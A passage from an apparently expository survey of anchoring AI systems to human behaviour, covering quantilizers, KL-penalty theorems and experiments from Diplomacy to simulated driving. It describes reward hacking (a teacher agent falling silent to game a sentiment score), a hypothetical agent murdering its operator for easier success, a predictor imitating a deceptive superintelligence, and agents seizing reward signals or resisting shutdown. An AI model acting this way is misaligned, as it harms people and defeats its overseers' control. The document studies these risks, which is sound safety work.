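The post also considers a system that picks among all actions whose scores are within some percentage of the best. Such a system would seldom pick a mediocre action, but it would more often pick a ruinous one. It would also lose the quantilizer's cap, because actions that score close to the best may have almost no prior mass.

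Another idea in the post is to change the task so that safe successes become common. If the goal is a paperclip, the designers can give no credit for more than one and leave equipment for melting steel within the robot's reach. They can then see at least one safe way to get full marks, and many small variations on it are probably safe too. This works because people already know how to make a paperclip, but designers couldn't choose the equipment for a cure that nobody understands.

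A statistical version of these drawings treats the score as the true value plus an independent error. Thomas, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, finds that hard selection, like a weak KL penalty, keeps raising true value when the errors are light-tailed. For example, if value and error follow the same bell curve, outputs that score six points above average have a true value three points above average, on average. With heavy-tailed errors, the top-scoring outputs are only average in value, which is disappointing but harmless. The tail is dangerous only if something makes harm and high scores occur together.

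### The murderous shortcut

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, described one way this can happen in "The murderous shortcut", a post from October 2024. An AI agent has N steps to build a Lego tower of N bricks while a human operator stands nearby, so every step has to add a brick. At each step the agent does one of four things:

- It places a normal brick, with probability 1/4.
- It places a wobbly brick, with probability 1/4.
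- It presses a button that murders the operator and also places a normal brick, with probability p.
- It does nothing, with probability 1/2 − p.

Kwa supposes that safety training has pushed p down to 10^-20. Further training then guarantees that the agent finishes the tower, which Kwa models by conditioning on success. The result is the prior filtered by a verifier that checks the tower but not the operator.

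In the simpler version of the game, the tower can use either kind of brick. The probability of completing it is (1/2)^N without a murder and (1/2 + p)^N by any means. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that a completed tower involved no murder, which is (1 + 2p)^-N. With p at 10^-20, that chance stays above one half until the tower has about 3.5 × 10^19 bricks.

In the other version, the operator is clumsy and will knock the tower over if the agent places any wobbly brick while the operator is alive. An innocent success requires N normal bricks in a row, which has probability (1/4)^N. If the first murder comes at step k, the agent must have placed k − 1 normal bricks before it, with probability (1/4)^(k−1), and the murder has probability p. After that, every action except doing nothing keeps the tower going, so each of the remaining N − k steps succeeds with probability 1/2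 + p.

Multiplying these together and dividing by (1/4)^N gives the odds of a first murder at step k against an innocent success, 4p(2 + 4p)^(N−k). Adding the odds for every step from 1 to N gives a geometric series with the total

4p((2 + 4p)^N − 1)/(1 + 4p).

Since p is so small, this is very close to 4p × 2^N, and each extra brick doubles the odds.

| Bricks in the tower | Chance of murder if wobbly bricks are fine | Chance of murder if the operator is clumsy |
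|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 × 10^-19 | 4 × 10^-14 |
| 40 | 8 × 10^-19 | 4 × 10^-8 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^-18 | 4.4% |
| 65 | 1.3 × 10^-18 | 60% |
| 75 | 1.5 × 10^-18 | 99.9% |

The chance of murder passes 50% at 65 bricks. Safety training that made murder a million times rarer would raise that threshold by only 20 bricks. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, Kwa puts the necessary p at about 2^-1000, or one in 10^301, which no training could achieve.

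The murder itself adds only one brick, as an ordinary action would, but it doubles the number of acceptable actions at every later step. Kwa expects power to work similarly outside the game. An AI that copied itself onto 1,000 servers, for example, would have far more options for as long as the copies ran.

A quantilizer does no better here, because u/d is so low. With 75 bricks, fewer than one in 10^18 attempts from the original distribution includes a murder. Setting q at one in a trillion would keep the chance of murder below one in a million, but the chance of finishing the tower innocently would be less than one in 10^33.

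Kwa finds similar results in several variants, including a maze in which murder opens a route half as long. If the agent can murder only on its first turn, the odds are 2p × 2^N, which delays the 50% point by one brick. Lowering the risk of collapse makes more difference. If each wobbly brick had only a 10% chance of bringing the tower down, the odds would grow by about 5% per brick, and murder would become the more likely explanation of success at about 830 bricks.

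Kwa calls the assumptions unrealistic and the result "mostly just interesting". The game leaves out the shape of the AI's goals, any tendency of training to favour some kinds of plan, and human oversight. Kwa also thinks training on human feedback can probably do better than giving murder a small fixed probability at every step.

The game also assumes an unskilled builder, who places a wobbly brick as often as a normal one. Suppose instead that the base policy imitates a skilled person who places an acceptable brick 99% of the time while the operator is present, and always does so once the operator is dead. The odds of murder are then about 100p × (1/0.99)^N, which reaches 1 at about 4,100 bricks. At that length, the skilled builder's chance of finishing innocently is only about 10^-18. So a 75-brick tower is dangerous because innocent success is so improbable that a murder followed by an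 easy job is the likelier way to succeed, not merely because the tower takes 75 steps. A better model of skilled human behaviour delays the point at which murder becomes likelier, but a superhuman task is one where even skilled people almost never succeed.

### An AI as the predicted author

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, give a different reason to distrust the tail. They treat a language model as a predictor of the texts that the world would produce. A prompt is then evidence about what sort of world contains that text, and the model predicts what would come next in such a world. They think the most promising use of such a model is to have it predict people doing difficult research in a world without powerful AI. But the better the requested work is, the less plausible it is that a person wrote it.

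Their example is an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the best explanation for such a game would have been two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have been a computer. This inference is harmless for chess but dangerous when a model is asked for a full solution to the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. The model might treat a deceptive AI as the most likely author and predict the text that such an AI would publish to manipulate its readers. Jermyn had a similar worry about keeping the best of many samples.

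Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a hostile superintelligence already existing and being willing to fake whatever text the developers ask for. If people had a one in 1,000 chance of producing the text themselves, a human author is a thousand times more likely than the hostile AI. If their chance was one in a billion, the AI is a thousand times more likely. The model will therefore tend to give the hostile AI's answer when developers ask for text that people had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing.

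The calculation assumes that a hostile AI would certainly produce the requested text. If it would do so only one time in a thousand, the baseline falls to one in a billion. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this, but they think the baseline could be quite high by the time anyone has built such a capable predictor, because its predictions would reflect uncertainty about what other laboratories had already made.

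A model can try to act as a malign superintelligence would if it grasps that hostile AIs could exist and might try to deceive people. It does not need to have seen a superintelligence or to be one. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to act the same way. Listening to that researcher would be unwise, even though the researcher has only human abilities. That seems right, but careful readers have some chance of catching a deception of human quality.

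Hubinger and colleagues offer some evidence that models already make such inferences. They asked a GPT-3.5 model for an essay on the future of AI, and after writing it, the model attributed the essay to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the top of the page instead, it gave the name Sophia. This evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, the model's training to follow instructions may have made it more inclined to describe itself as an AI.

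### Making a human author more plausible

Most of the proposed remedies try to make the model more likely to attribute good work to humans. Developers could ask for research from a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or one in which a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to carry on. Powerful AI would be less likely to appear later in such a world. But an AI that already exists could also fake the evidence for the disaster, and if the model assigns the disaster a low enough probability, it will treat fakery as the more likely explanation.

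Training only on old data would make the model predict text from a time when a hidden superintelligence was less plausible, but the model would then lack recent knowledge. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict any. The data would no longer support that lesson if some AI-written text remained, and a hostile AI could get people to write for it. Developers could also describe a world in which laboratories build AI by safer methods, so that any AI author is more likely to be benign, but they would need to know which methods are safer.

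Splitting up the work helps when the parts don't depend on one another. Suppose a project needs three breakthroughs, each with a one in 1,000 chance of coming from people, and the baseline chance of a hostile AI author is again one in a million. All three together have a one-in-a-billion chance of coming from people, so if the developer asks for them at once, the hostile AI is the likelier author. If the developer asks for each one separately, the hostile AI is a thousand times less likely than people to be the author each time, and the combined risk is about 0.3%.

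But the developer cannot safely feed the first breakthrough into the request for the second. A year's research that appears overnight is even less probable than the same research done in a year, so the risk goes back up. This makes long chains of reasoning, in which each result builds on the last, the hardest work to obtain safely. The risk also adds up across many separate requests, unless the model is already sure whether hostile AIs exist, in which case every answer comes from the same kind of author.

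Hubinger and colleagues also considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs. They were pessimistic because few of the outputs people want can take that form, and they chose to assume that looking at a hostile AI's output is always fatal. If that assumption is too severe, a verifier is more useful than they concluded.

Their last suggestion is to limit how much is asked of the model. They think careful conditioning might reach the best work that any conceivable group of people could do, but that asking for anything fully beyond that practically guarantees an AI author. They would make increasingly implausible requests and stop when the answers no longer improved. This concedes that anchoring gives up results that no group of people could produce, but it leaves room for work far better than any living person could do, provided that a large team working for decades could have done it.

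### Replies to the predicted-author argument

Hudson (2024), in *The Case for Predictive Models*, defended the general approach and pointed out that developers can use a predictor without asking it to invent anything. People could write all the plans, have the model forecast the results, and judge those forecasts themselves. This avoids the predicted-author problem for the plans, but it also rules out plans that people could not have thought of.

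One commenter on *The Case for Predictive Models* expected a predictor imitating a deceptive AI to remain a huge and important problem. Another called the safety proposal extremely dubious, because developers can hardly tell what a given prompt has led the model to assume. If they keep changing the prompt until the answers look better, they are again selecting for answers that look good. This commenter also thought that models will need to understand that they are AIs, and may then stop predicting human researchers. Hudson mostly agreed about current models, but expected the problems in question to appear in more powerful ones.

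The sceptic's objection weakens the warning as well as the remedy. If models do not infer who would have written a text, describing an imaginary world to them will not make them safer, but an overly ambitious request will not make them imitate a hostile author either. The size of the danger therefore depends on how closely a trained model resembles a pure predictor, a question Hubinger and colleagues leave open for models trained with reinforcement learning.

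Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to build a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true instead of continuing someone's text. They would label most of the training data as records of who claimed what, and when, and the model would base its estimates on those records. It would treat a manipulative essay as something to explain rather than continue.

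Bengio and colleagues also argue that training would very rarely produce a dangerous predictor. To cause harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training would not reward it for what happens after it answers. Their proof covers only harms that need many coordinated errors. In Kwa's game, by contrast, a single harmful act makes every later step easier.

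Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the labelling but do not supply an algorithm that meets them. Their predictor judges statements, so something else has to produce the molecule or the proof. They leave that to separate code, which would use the predictor to estimate the harm from each proposal and block the risky ones. The code would still have to search for superhuman proposals, so the contents of the tail matter for this design too.

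### Rare solutions that bring no power

Neither Kwa's game nor the predicted-author argument shows that harder tasks are more dangerous in general. In the version of the game where both kinds of brick will do, the probability of succeeding innocently at 75 bricks is only one in 2^75, but the chance of murder is still negligible because murder doesn't make the remaining steps any easier. Many hard intellectual problems may resemble this version, because nothing the solver could do to other people would make the answer easier to find.

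Hubinger and colleagues mention factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, as a problem whose answer is far easier to check than to produce. If a model may reply only with two numbers, which a calculator then multiplies, nearly every reply is wrong. The only replies that pass are the two factors in either order, so no harmful reply can score as high. An agent given the same problem, internet access and a month to work could break into thousands of other people's computers and use them for the calculation. The correct answer is the same, but some of the agent's ways to reach it involve gaining power.

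Two philosophers have questioned how often gaining power is useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examined the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. He gave an ideally rational agent randomly selected desires and asked what it would choose. He found that the agent would be biased towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave less to chance, but that there were no better than even odds that it would act to acquire resources or promote its own survival.

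One reader replied that none of Gallow's models includes actions comparable to acquiring resources. The reader added that a model with only one choice is irrelevant, because the thesis is about getting into a better position for later choices. Kwa's game has such a sequence of choices. Murdering the operator also leaves less to chance, so one of the biases Gallow found would favour it.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to theorems meant to prove that artificial agents will probably seek power. He applies them to a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and to another by Alexander Turner and colleagues. If he is right, those theorems do not establish that d is large, but their failure would not be evidence that power-seeking is rare. The theorems also concern what agents with various goals would choose, whereas d is the probability that a model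 of human behaviour assigns to harmful plans.

The optimistic case is therefore good for tasks in which the system only writes an answer and is scored only on that answer. It is weaker for long tasks in which the system acts in the world and other people can interfere. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems with unfinished objectives resisted being shut down, which is a milder version of Kwa's button. Developing a treatment for a disease involves both kinds of task. A model can propose a molecule in writing, but testing it requires laboratories, patients and many months, and at any point a shortcut could make the rest of the work easier.

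## Anchors built from a learned model of people

Developers have to anchor a system to a model's predictions of what people would do, rather than to people themselves. If those predictions are wrong about rare behaviour, the system can stay very close to the model while doing things that no person ever would.

An AI system can be close to a model of a person, and the model close to the person, while the system's KL divergence from the person is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, a model of that person gives pressing it a probability of 0.5%, and an AI system copies the model exactly. The system's KL divergence from the model is zero, and the person's is about 0.005 nats. But the system's divergence from the person is infinite, because the system sometimes presses the button and the person never does. This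 can happen because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances that guarantees two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other.

Training makes this gap hard to close. A model trained to predict human text is penalized heavily for giving too little probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do. An anchor has to avoid the second error. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that no imitator can be sure of avoiding it on questions it has not seen. In the proof, every question has two possible answers. The imitator has to give some probability to at least one of them, and some possible demonstrator would never choose that answer. But both answers are correct, so an infinite divergence from a person does not necessarily mean anything is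 wrong.

### A cheap switch after something new happens

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly. The method assigns a starting weight to every program that might be producing the data, halving the weight for each extra bit of code, then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts. Here the data are the past actions of trusted people, and a reinforcement-learning agent has a KL budget that limits how far it can depart from the imitator over the rest of its lifetime.

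For any program that predicts the people well, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the first chance to email the White House. From then on, the second program predicts actions that would earn nearly the highest possible reward. It needs extra code to recognise the event, compute the reward and store the threshold at which a plan is good enough, plus a fixed amount of code to search for the plan.

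If the extra code is Δ bits long, the twin starts with 2^-Δ of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot change that ratio. Since every program has such a twin, the twins together hold at least 2^-Δ of the total weight when the event arrives. The imitator therefore assigns every course of action at least 2^-Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy assigns it. That policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most about 0.69 nats per bit of extra code, however long the agent acts. The plan itself can be long and intricate, because this bound depends only on the length of the instructions for finding it.

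An agent can imitate people until such an event without using any of its permitted divergence from them, then use all of it. If the limit allows the switch, the best policy within that limit earns at least as much reward as the near-optimal one. Cohen and colleagues assume that permanently securing nearly maximal reward requires unsafe behavior, such as seizing control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. Under that assumption, the agent is dangerous even if the people it is anchored to would never behave that way.

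The theorem does not show that every budget is unsafe. If the extra code were 500 bits long, the switch could use up to 347 nats, far more than the 13.8 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million treatment certain. But over a million tokens, 347 nats is only 0.00035 nats per token, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total rather than the per-token figure.

More human data barely lengthens the extra code. Only the description of the event has to grow, because the simplest events will already have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description of the simplest event yet to happen grows in length more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

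The event can even be a date, such as the next step whose number is a power of two. After a million steps of data, that step is 2^20, and the exponent 20 takes five binary digits to write. After a trillion steps, it is 2^40, and 40 takes six digits. A million times more data therefore makes the event only about one bit harder to describe, which adds roughly 0.7 nats to the penalty for the switch.

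Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure of how much two distributions differ, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent limited in this way raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward, even if the anchor perfectly copies the trusted people. A finite KL budget at least rules out anything with zero probability under the anchor.

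### The teacher that stopped talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. Its base version served as the anchor and also played a student. They trained an agent to play the student's teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies scored as positive on a small sentiment classifier, with more positive replies earning more reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

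They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but could not find a strength that worked. A weak penalty became irrelevant once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, and a strong one stopped it from learning at all. They therefore built a strict limit into the agent, set at a total of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because its silence tended to produce empty replies from the student, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few replies, because once the conversation had gone quiet, the base model also predicted silence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and so more rewards. With 10 nats, it could not produce silence as reliably, and the limit was too tight for it to change the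 spacing.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time, and better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. It also rated the base model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of comparisons. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budgets, the 20-nat agent gave an even larger share of empty replies, although its average divergence per token had halved.

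Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them. Making a behaviour certain when it normally occurs once in 22,000 conversations takes about 10 nats, and they doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you." This is plausible, but they did not measure how often such transcripts appear in the training data, and web text contains many blank lines and broken formatting.

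The experiment did not test the theory's claim that policies which earn nearly the maximum reward are simple because they can be described as maximising it. Silence is simple instead because it is an easy pattern to continue. The agent was also far too weak to seize control of its reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a learned anchor penalises some inhuman behaviour only slightly, but not that this extends to catastrophic behaviour.

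### Which behaviour is cheap

A pessimist might conclude that learned anchors give up capability without providing safety, because they penalise crude harmful behaviour lightly and intricate useful work heavily.

The theorem does not support this by itself, because its proof applies to any goal with a short description. An instruction to find a proof that a given checker will accept takes little code. Under the ideal imitator, a proof that no mathematician could find might therefore incur no larger a penalty than seizing the reward signal. The ideal imitator penalises goals more when they take a long time to state, such as curing a disease without doing any of the countless things that people would object to. Leaving out the objections shortens the description and so reduces the penalty. The ideal anchor therefore favours crude goals over carefully qualified ones, though it does not favour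 harm over usefulness as such.

Actual language models cannot search through every possible plan, so the probability of each step matters more. Suppose a proof needs 50 ideas, and the model has a one in ten chance of producing each once the previous ones are in place. Making the proof certain would require about 115 nats. With a limit of 20 nats, which was enough to silence the teacher, the model would produce the proof at most about 18% of the time. This fits the pessimist's conclusion, but a cyberattack that needed 50 equally unlikely steps would require just as many nats. Harm that takes skill requires few nats only if the model can already carry it out and a few tokens are enough to start it, as they might be if the model had learned to predict a deceptive AI author.

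Researchers disagree about whether language models resemble the ideal imitator. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. Cohen and colleagues concede that the ideal is unrealistic, but regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They think a failure in the ideal case should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded.

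The assumption that nearly maximal reward requires unsafe behaviour is reasonable for an agent that collects rewards over many years and could be switched off at any time. But it doesn't fit a system that submits a single proof for grading, because an honest, valid proof already earns the maximum reward.

### Imitation without an optimiser

The danger in the theorem comes from an agent that looks for reward among behaviours the imitator cannot rule out. Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) considers the imitator alone. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, so better training should make this less likely.

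The weakness in this argument is that no person has ever had overwhelming power, so there is little historical evidence of what people would do with it. An imitator that somehow acquired such power would have to guess what a person would do. It is more reassuring that an imitator of ordinary people would probably not know how to acquire it.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitators could be dangerous. David Krueger's argument, which is close to the theorem, is that achieving a goal optimally is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a person would, so an imitator might learn the simpler idea and act on it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that a hypothesis in which people act normally in most contexts and optimally in a few would be oddly cumbersome.

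The twin programs in the theorem contain exactly this cumbersome assumption, and the ideal imitator still gives them some weight. The two papers are compatible as long as that weight is small. If the twins needed 100 extra bits and held only the minimum share, the imitator would follow them about once in 10^30 occasions, but an optimiser could make their behaviour certain with a KL divergence of 69 nats from the imitator. The theorem sets only a minimum on the twins' share, so it does not prove that an imitator would be safe.

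Another argument is that training might create a hidden planner inside the imitator, and that this planner would copy people until developers release the system, then pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training the planner would be useful only for approving the output of whichever part of the network does the imitating. Since that takes no planning, they expect training to replace the planner with something simpler. They are less confident in this reply than in their others because it depends on the design of the network.

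They conclude that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from systems that plan over the long term to maximise reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep the optimiser but anchor it to the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which deliberately underestimates how likely people are to do anything. The imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person it imitates. A hypothesis stays in the set if its weight is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined weight of itself and every more likely hypothesis. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives that action. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

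Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Clients would leave if their recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's choices. Over 20 runs, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, or on about 4% of the steps in which a client wanted a restaurant.

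As long as the correct hypothesis is in the set, the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to an action cannot be higher than the true one, so the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. Any system within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the actual person, and anything the person would never do has zero probability. This closes the gap in the button example. The chance that the correct hypothesis ever drops out of the set is at most α divided by its starting weight.

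A second theorem limits how often the imitator asks for help. It shows that the cubed probabilities of asking, summed over infinitely many steps, have a finite total. But for the travel agent, the limit on that total is about 10^50 if every hypothesis starts with the same weight. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an imitator can manage with few questions much better than the theorem does.

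Both guarantees hold only if the hypotheses include the correct description of the person from the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. Developers also have to choose α without knowing the starting weight of that description. The full version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues do not know how to approximate it for language models. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend one without a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

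They also concede that any anchor of this kind could limit superhuman intelligence, and offer a route only to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Pessimism can increase the loss. If the actual person had a one-in-a-million chance of proposing the treatment, but the chance was one in a billion under one leading hypothesis, making the proposal certain would take 20.7 nats instead of 13.8. The hypotheses are also most likely to disagree about unsolved problems, where the system would ask the person for help but the person would not know the answer either.

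### Versions that a computer could run

More recent work has made this kind of caution easier to compute, usually by requiring less of it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and assumes that what it learned in one situation mostly applies to similar ones. The paper proves that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often, even though some mistakes are permanent. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. When it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the average shortfall given by the formula only roughly halves over the first million steps.

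Superhuman work requires the agent to do better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues mention an earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent eventually does as well as possible, even if its mentor does not. This lets the agent surpass its mentor safely, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy's proof also assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

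*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent do nothing when a situation looks too unfamiliar. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn what to do.

The leading hypotheses can also be about harm instead of human behaviour. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) bounds the probability that an action is harmful by the highest estimate from any of these hypotheses. A treatment that no person would have thought of could pass a safety check based on this bound, but it would fail if it were dangerous under even one leading hypothesis. Scientists often cannot rule that out for a new molecule without testing it.

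*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the method closest to a practical pessimistic imitator. The method needs several models, some number s of which are safe, but it doesn't need to know which ones. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model, then finds the probability each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer.

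The probability of any kind of harm is then at most R times the average for the s safest models. In a small test, one of three image sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would produce such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling with R set to 4 produced none in 30 attempts and always gave an answer. That source was easy to detect because it gave all its probability to a single picture each time.

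This cap applies to useful outputs as well as harmful ones. Suppose two safe models each give the formula for a working treatment a probability of one in a million, and a third, much better model gives it one half. With s set to 2, each round still has only a one in a million chance of producing the formula, because the better model does not raise it. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit because a lone "genius" could also be the malicious model.

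A more immediate problem is that even harmless language models seldom give similar probabilities to the same long text, so the method would nearly always decline to answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that after R rejections it tosses a coin and, on one result, returns a stored candidate instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues expect more agreement on short, tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas. For an undiscovered treatment, such agreement would help only if several safe models already gave the right molecule a fairly high probability.

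## Experiments on what anchoring costs

Researchers have to measure how much an anchor reduces capability on a real task. In multiplayer games and simulated driving, agents that stayed close to human behaviour performed almost as well as agents without an anchor, and sometimes better. When researchers trained language models on mathematics with a reliable checker, an anchor lowered one small model's accuracy by eight percentage points, and several developers now train without one. But people or base models already succeed fairly often at nearly all of these tasks, so the results are weak evidence about solutions that they would almost never produce.

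### Quantilizers in three simple games

Carey tested quantilizers in the same 2019 paper that extended Taylor's guarantee. He took three standard reinforcement-learning games and gave the agent an explicit reward that differed from the real goal:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish line as fast as possible, but the reward is how far right it moves. An agent that maximised the reward stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished.
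- In Hopper, a simulated robot should travel forward without falling, but the reward is its average forward lean. The agent leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. The reward is the ordinary game score, and the agent trapped the ball.

Carey recorded 901 demonstrations of Mountain Car by playing it himself. He and a student recorded 3,835 for Hopper in about four hours, and he took 380 for Video Pinball from a public collection. To build each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by explicit reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate those. He reports results for q at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although he gives the range as 0.125 to 0.5 when describing the method.

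The quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agents at the real goal in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in Hopper, with q at 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's summary that quantilization outperformed the baselines is therefore correct for the reward-maximising agents, but correct for imitation only in Hopper.

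Video Pinball should in theory have been the best case, because the hidden part of the reward there can only be a loss, as the guarantee requires. A shortage of data may partly explain the disappointing results. Keeping the top 1% leaves about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, and a network can't learn much from four games. A quantilizer that learns only from selected human attempts is also unlikely to do much better than the best of them. The experiments therefore tested whether an anchor prevents reward hacking, not how much superhuman performance it gives up.

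### Human-like play in Diplomacy, chess and Go

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can cooperate only through their moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) trained a model to imitate human players, then used it to anchor a program that searches for good moves. The program maximises its expected score minus λ times its KL divergence from the human model.

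A small λ makes the anchor very weak. Suppose one move's expected score is one percentage point higher than another's. The program multiplies the human odds of choosing the better move by about 1.1 when λ is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.001.

Jacob and colleagues measured strength by playing each program against six copies of the human model, and human-likeness by how often the program predicted the moves in 226 real games. With a fairly strong anchor (λ = 0.1), the program predicted human moves about as well as the pure imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weak anchor (λ = 0.001), it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and was also about 6% better at predicting human moves.

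However, even the search without a penalty was anchored to human play. Every version of the program used the crude cut-off again, considering at most 30 moves per player, drawn from the most likely ones under the human model. The experiment shows that a further penalty weakens play only slightly once a program has already excluded unusual moves, but it cannot show how much excluding them weakened play.

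Cooperation is less likely to explain the results in chess and Go, which are purely competitive games. Jacob and colleagues added search to Maia, a family of chess models that imitate players of particular ratings. The model for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves by itself and 54.3% with a moderately anchored search. Weakening the anchor further lowered accuracy to 52.4%. In Go, the best setting raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the search also won more than 90% of games against the imitation model alone.

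Improving an imitator can at first make it more human-like, probably because strong players plan ahead and an imitator without search copies their planning badly. An anchored system can therefore improve somewhat without becoming less human-like, but only up to the level of the people it imitates. The researchers did not test the chess programs against people or against the best engines, which play at a superhuman level without a human model.

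*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to training and tested it against people. Its agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself while assuming that the other players followed human habits to varying degrees. It then played while weakly anchored to those habits itself. The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous people. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating, a standard estimate of playing strength.

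This is good evidence that a weakly anchored system can outplay nearly all the people in a field that included experts. But Diplomacy rewards human-like play more than most tasks do, because a player needs to predict the others and be predictable to them. DORA, an earlier agent that learned without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where there is nobody to cooperate with, but played poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself. Starting DORA's training from a model of human play helped, but the resulting agents still drifted away from play that suited people. Finding a molecule doesn't require coordinating with anyone, so there is no similar reason for an anchor to help.

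### Driving with half an hour of human data

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much human data an anchor needs. Their simulated cars learned by driving among copies of themselves. A car earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. With only this reward, a car could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as long as its copies did the same.

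The researchers first trained a model to imitate human drivers, using between ten minutes and 30 hours of recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company. They then froze the model and trained agents for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a penalty for diverging from it. They tested each agent in 10,000 new scenes of about nine seconds, where all the other road users repeated what real people had done. The table shows the results beside those for SMART, a model trained mainly by imitation.

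| Agent | Human driving data | Reached the destination safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | none | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
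| SMART | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

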